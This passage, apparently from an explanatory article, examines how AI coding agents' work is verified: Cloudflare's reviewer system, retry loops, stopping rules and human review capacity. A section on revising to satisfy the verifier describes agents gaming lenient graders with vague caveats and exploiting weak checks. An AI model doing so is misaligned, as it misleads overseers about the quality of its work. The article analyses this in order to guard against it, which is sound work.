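All these tests have short answers that a program can count, but a code review produces a list of findings. If one reviewer notices that the Easter function fails in 2480 and four others don't, a majority vote would throw out the only correct finding. For code, it makes more sense to collect the findings from separate reviewers and then test each one.

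### Cloudflare's reviewer

The internet company Cloudflare combines several of these rules in its system for reviewing merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (April 2026) describes the system.

Up to seven specialist agents read a change, each looking for one kind of problem: security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, company engineering rules, or outdated instructions for AI agents. Their prompts also list what to ignore. For example, the security agent may not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Changes of up to 10 lines normally get one general reviewer, and the review costs 20 cents on average. Changes that exceed 100 lines or affect security-sensitive files get the full team, and the review costs $1.68 on average.

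The specialists don't debate or vote. They send their findings to a coordinator, which runs on a stronger model, either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative, trivial or wrong. If it isn't sure about one, it reads the source code. It then makes a decision according to fixed rules:

| What remains after filtering | Decision |
|---|---|
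| Nothing, or only trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Only suggestions, or some warnings but no risk to the live service | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that together suggest a risk | Withdraw any earlier approval |
| A critical finding, or a risk to the live service | Block the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so a single warning doesn't stop a change. This reduces the harm from false alarms but lets a change through when the author ignores a correct warning.

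When the developer pushes a new version, the coordinator gets its previous review and any replies. It closes the findings that the developer has fixed and repeats the others. If the developer replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged", it treats the finding as closed. If the developer replied "I disagree", it reads the reason and either closes the finding or argues back. A person can also end the dispute by writing "break glass", which forces approval whatever the system found.

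It makes sense for the coordinator to read the reasons, because developers often know things that the reviewer doesn't. Cynthia and colleagues found 112 cases in which developers defended code as intentional. Of these, 64 concerned the particular context, 37 concerned expected behaviour, and only 11 were a matter of preference. But the coordinator could give in to a confident reply, as the critic did in Qiu and Gill's test. Cloudflare doesn't report how often the coordinator yields, or how often it is right to do so.

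Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. The reviews produced 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, which Cloudflare reports as 0.6 percent of merge requests. Cloudflare says it is prouder of this figure than of any other.

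That low rate doesn't show that the findings were right, because most merge requests had no block to override. Cloudflare's breakdown by specialist lists 7,425 critical findings. If each had blocked a different merge request, the 288 overrides would be about 4 percent of the blocked ones. The share could be higher, because one merge request can have several critical findings and the system repeats unfixed ones. This estimate is rough, since the breakdown leaves out about 14,000 findings and engineers may also have forced approval for other reasons, such as an outage at an AI provider.

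Engineers could also deal with a wrong finding in easier ways that don't count as overrides. They could ignore a warning that didn't block the merge, write "won't fix", or make a small unnecessary change.

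## When should the loop stop and a person decide?

If a verifier rejects an agent's work, the agent can revise and resubmit it for as long as someone pays for the attempts. Each attempt gives the agent another chance to get the work right, but also adds to the risk that the verifier will pass something wrong.

### Retrying until something passes

Take the verifier from the earlier example, which passes 90 percent of right outputs and 30 percent of wrong ones. Suppose the agent starts afresh after every rejection and stops at the first pass, and that the attempts are independent. If the agent is right 80 percent of the time, about 8 percent of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. If it is right only 10 percent of the time, the share is much higher:

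0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 75%

Retrying changes neither figure, because every attempt faces the same odds. It only makes it more likely that something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the share of tasks that end with right, accepted work after up to N attempts:

right and accepted = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. For the weaker agent, a is 0.09 and s is 0.36. After one attempt, it delivers correct work on 9 percent of tasks and wrong work that passed the verifier on 27 percent. After ten attempts, those shares rise to just under 25 percent and 74 percent. With a single attempt, the verifier would have rejected the output on 64 percent of tasks, and someone would have known that those tasks needed help.

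If the verifier in such a loop rejects right work, the agent has to try again, but if it accepts wrong work, the loop ends with the fault still there. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compared two ways of checking what web agents had done. A model judging the results directly accepted 98.6 percent of the right ones and 31.7 percent of the wrong ones. Programs that the model wrote to check the results accepted 77.8 percent of the right ones and 3.5 percent of the wrong ones. At these rates, 74 percent of the weaker agent's accepted work would be wrong with direct judgment, compared with 29 percent with the programs. The agent would need about nine attempts per accepted output with the programs and fewer than three with direct judgment.

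Some verifiers reject every solution, right or wrong. In one set of tests by Yin and colleagues, 68 to 75 of the 222 checking programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote did this. A loop without a limit would never end on those tasks.

### Why later passes are less reliable

The argument about retries comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first published as "Inference Scaling fLaws". It found that many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts to write code that passed the tests. Many researchers had hoped that such retries would let a weak, cheap model match a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in a programming benchmark, accepted those that passed its original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. The weaker the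 model, the more of its accepted solutions failed. One accepted solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

The team also calculated the best limit on attempts when accepting a wrong solution does harm. If that harm was four times the benefit of accepting a right solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. If the harm was large enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

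The limit is low because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass early, which leaves mostly hard ones for the later attempts. The table applies the same verifier to 100 tasks: 80 easy ones that the agent gets right 80 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones that it gets right 10 percent of the time.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of these that are hard | Outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
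|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 70 | 15% |
| 2 | 30 | 42% | 18 | 25% |
| 3 | 12 | 68% | 6 | 41% |
| 4 | 6 | 86% | 3 | 57% |

An output that passes on the fourth attempt is more likely wrong than right, even though the verifier is as accurate as it was on the first. A team should therefore record how many attempts each pass took. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the same advice for flaky tests, whose results change even when the code doesn't. If a team reruns a flaky test until it passes and keeps only the last result, it will accept more work that passed by chance.

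Later tests support the main points. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved maths problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96 percent of the time. Calculated from the model's measured success rate on each problem, the figure was 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding verifiers may not help much either, since a third of the wrong answers on another set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

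On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar also confirmed that verifiers pass a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs, as Zhou and colleagues had found for other kinds of problems. Accepted programs from a stronger model can still be more reliable, because the model writes fewer wrong ones.

Retries fix some failures. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests each. Every model failed 44 of the chains on its first attempt, and 19 of those remained uncompleted by any model after eight attempts each. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, allowed two small models one retry on each of 72 tasks. Success rose from 51 to 60 percent for one model and from 56 to 63 percent for the other, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The checks also passed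 25 wrong programs from one model and 11 from the other. These programs were never retried because a pass ended the loop, so even if every retry had succeeded, the models would have reached only 76 and 88 percent.

Small error rates compound over a long task. If q is the share of accepted steps that are wrong, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the chance of at least one error in n accepted steps as 1 − (1 − q)^n. Even with the good agent, whose accepted steps are wrong 7.7 percent of the time, a chain of ten accepted steps would contain an error 55 percent of the time.

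### Revising to satisfy the verifier

Real attempts are seldom independent, because the agent usually reads the verifier's findings and revises its work. A finding such as "it returns 2 May for 2480" gives the agent something to repair, but feedback isn't always better than starting again. Rykhtik also had the models repair the rejected program using the error report. One model solved 38 tasks this way and 43 by starting again, while the other solved 46 and 45. Neither difference was significant.

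Revision can also improve the verdict without improving the work. Suppose the rubric requires the helmet report to mention the main evidence against its conclusion, and the agent adds "Some studies have reached different results." A lenient grader might now pass the page, but the official still wouldn't know what those studies found. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested similarly answered criticism of their research with caveats instead of better data.

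This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent changes whatever the verifier flags and leaves the rest alone. Stroebl and colleagues warn that agents can also learn to exploit a weak check instead of doing the task. They cite earlier research in which optimising a model against an imperfect measure of quality eventually lowered the real quality.

One precaution is to keep some checks out of the loop. The agent could revise the Easter function against tests for 2024 and 2480, while the maintainer holds back a test for 2100. If the function passes the first two tests but fails the third, the revisions probably fitted particular dates instead of correcting the rule. For the report, someone who hasn't seen the rubric could read the page and say what it concludes. Each held-back check works only once, because the agent can revise for it after seeing the result.

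### A second round of review

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested whether another round of review finds errors the first one missed, using the 30 artifacts from the earlier experiments, each with five planted errors. A fresh Claude Opus 4.6 session reviewed an artifact and wrote questions about it. Another session answered them in the author's place, and a third reviewed the unchanged artifact with the questions and answers attached. In another condition, the second reviewer saw only the artifact, and Song pooled the two reviews. The table gives averages per artifact.

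| Review | Planted errors found | False findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Second review of the artifact alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

The second review with questions and answers raised the number of false findings by 62 percent. The original figures show that recall also rose, from 52.9 to 60.7 percent, although Song's later paper on using a second model says the increase in false findings came "without improving recall". On average, the second round added 0.37 correct findings and 3.24 false ones, so about one new finding in ten was correct. That is below the 19 percent at which a finding became worth reporting in the earlier example.

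Song suggests that a reviewer who has to find something new starts inventing faults once the obvious ones are gone. In a pilot, some reviewers also criticised the answers to the questions instead of the artifact.

This is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Song tested one model on planted errors. Some findings counted as false may have been real errors that nobody had planted. Song also counted repeated descriptions of the same error against a review's precision, which penalises longer reviews, although the single review still leads on the reported averages without this penalty. The best result, an F1 of 39.3 percent, came from running three separate reviews and keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of them.

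The experiment isn't evidence against checking a repair, because Song's second reviewers looked for new faults in work that nobody had changed. After an agent revises its work, the verifier only has to confirm that the reported faults are gone and that the changes haven't introduced others.

### Stopping rules

In *Give the Branch a Fresh Reviewer*, part of a course on building coding agents from the web hosting company Vercel, the builder gets two chances to revise before a person takes over. A verifier checks out the code in a separate environment, reruns the relevant checks that use the fewest resources, and judges each requirement with evidence. It can approve the change, request specific revisions, or reject it because the whole approach is wrong.

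The page gives no evidence for a limit of two revisions, but the earlier table suggests a reason for a low limit. After the original attempt and two revisions have failed, 86 percent of the tasks still open are hard, and an output accepted on the next attempt would be wrong more often than right. Different rates would give a different limit. A high limit also gives an agent that can't do the task more chances to have its work accepted. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the verifier has to err only once for faulty work to get through. If it passes 30 percent of wrong outputs, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent.

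A limit on attempts is only a backstop, because the reason for a failure often shows earlier whether another attempt could help:

| What happened | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The verifier found a specific, reproducible fault | Let the agent repair it, then check the repair |
| The same fault remains after two revisions | Give it to a person |
| The agent and the verifier read the request differently | Ask whoever made the request, without waiting for more attempts |
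| The check crashed or couldn't reach a service | Rerun or repair the check, and leave the work alone |
| The remaining findings are trivial or matters of taste | Stop and accept the work |

Reruns of crashed checks need a limit too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that repeats a failed tool call at most twice, after waits of one and two seconds, and then lets the agent decide how to continue. Every short interruption cleared up within the limit, but retries never helped when the agent had permanently lost its working environment.

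The person who takes over needs a question they can answer quickly. For the Easter function, a log of three failed revisions would be much less useful than "Should the function return Gregorian or Julian dates? For 2480, they are 5 May and 19 April." If the dispute is about a fact, the hand-over should include the disputed line and the evidence from both sides.

### Which work should a person read?

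Risk is the most obvious guide. A wrong amount in a payment system could cost customers money, which is more serious than the embarrassment of a wrong feast day in a calendar. The team should decide which changes need a person before the agent starts, so that nobody skips this step because the verifier approved the change. Cloudflare sorts changes by size and by whether they touch sensitive files, but size alone is a poor guide, since a single line can stop users from logging in. Vercel has its verifier rate each change's risk to security, performance and compatibility, and its risk of side effects. The team can use those ratings to add scrutiny, but a verifier that misses a fault may also rate the change as safe.

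Disagreement between the verifier and the agent is another guide to when a person should decide. In the earlier example, the verifier flagged 22 of 100 pull requests, 14 of them faulty, and passed 6 faulty ones among the other 78. If a person reads only the flagged ones and judges them perfectly, the 14 faults get fixed, but the other 6 go through because the person never sees them.

A second verifier with the same error rates can send some of the 78 that passed to the person. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it flags about 11, including 4 of the 6 faulty ones. It would flag fewer if the two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. The faulty ones it misses have passed both checks, so they look safer than before.

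Only a sample of the work that passed can show how much is getting through. If a person reads 10 of the 78 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 6 faulty ones is 57 percent. The sample is more useful as a measurement than as a way to catch errors. Suppose the team repeats it on ten such batches and finds 8 faulty pull requests among 100 that passed. It can then estimate that 8 percent of passed work is wrong, or about 6 in every 78:

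estimated catch rate = 14 / (14 + 6) = 70%

A team can't calculate this figure from flagged work alone. The same 14 of 22 flags would be right whether the verifier had missed 6 errors or 60. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 3 percent, and a team that needs more certainty than that needs a larger sample.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a verifier on 229 retail tasks. The verifier rejected 83 of the 137 wrong outcomes and 16 of the 92 right ones, so 84 percent of its rejections were justified. A person who read only the rejections might have trusted the verifier, but 54 of the 130 outcomes it let through, or 42 percent, were wrong.

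A team can also use samples to decide when to check less. Anthropic's engineer reduced the evaluator's role after a stronger model made part of it unnecessary. A low error rate in a random sample would be good evidence for such a decision. The team has to keep sampling afterwards, because a new model or a new kind of task could change the rate. It should also sample more heavily from high-risk work and from work that passed only after several attempts, and record a separate error rate for each group.

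### Human review under pressure

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests, and active developers each opened twice as many as in early 2025.

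The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without commenting stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without commenting as before.

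The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. But these measures don't cover unnoticed faults, service failures, or code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on its use. He and colleagues advise companies to plan review capacity as they plan output, to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track code that people no longer read.

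The study can't establish why reviewers approved changes without comment. They may have trusted the AI reviews too much, been overloaded, or read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues cite warnings from research on automation in other fields that people rely too heavily on a system when they can't keep up with it. But reviewers didn't simply approve AI-written code without scrutiny. After accounting for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge.

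A team could test directly for over-reliance by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes and showing only one group an AI review that reports no problems. If that group missed more of the faults, the AI's approval would be making people less careful. Until the team has the results, it can ask the people who read its random samples to record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

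Findings on how often people review AI-assisted code in open-source projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members, even though newcomers are more likely to be unfamiliar with a project's unwritten rules.

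### What people are for

Some developers have stopped looking for bugs themselves. In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the software engineer Danjou describes going weeks without reading a full diff. Several AI reviewers look for faults in each change from different angles, and Danjou makes a final pass for things the agents couldn't know, such as a customer who left after an earlier version of the feature or an agreement in a chat not to touch a module before a release. Danjou accepts that the reviewers share blind spots, and relies on deterministic checks and the final pass to make up for them. Danjou also admits having no clean proof that the AI reviewers catch more than a single human reviewer would.

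A human referee is well suited to settling disputes that depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which calendar the users expect. Refereeing doesn't catch faults that every reviewer missed, because those faults cause no disagreement. Danjou's final pass helps with them only when the fault conflicts with something Danjou knows. The referee may also be needed less if the team writes down more of its knowledge or connects the agents to its chats and incident reports.

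ezyang, in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, gives review a purpose that better verifiers wouldn't remove. The author, who works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes AI-written code that keeps guarding against errors the rest of the program already rules out. An agent could fix that without any human review. The reviewer comments because the person who submitted the code either didn't read it or disagrees about what the program guarantees, and the two of them need to reach a shared view. Once they have, the author of the next change can correct such code before anyone else sees it.

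When agents write and maintain code, people may need less shared understanding of how a function works inside, but someone still has to decide what the program should do. The Easter dispute shows how easily two reasonable readers can differ about that. If one maintainer chooses Gregorian dates and approves the change without explaining why, the next maintainer may ask an agent to "fix" the dates. A comment explaining the choice would inform both the other maintainers and later agents.

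Such comments became rarer at the company that He and colleagues studied. Counting reversed changes wouldn't reveal this loss, because the code can keep working while fewer people know why it works the way it does.
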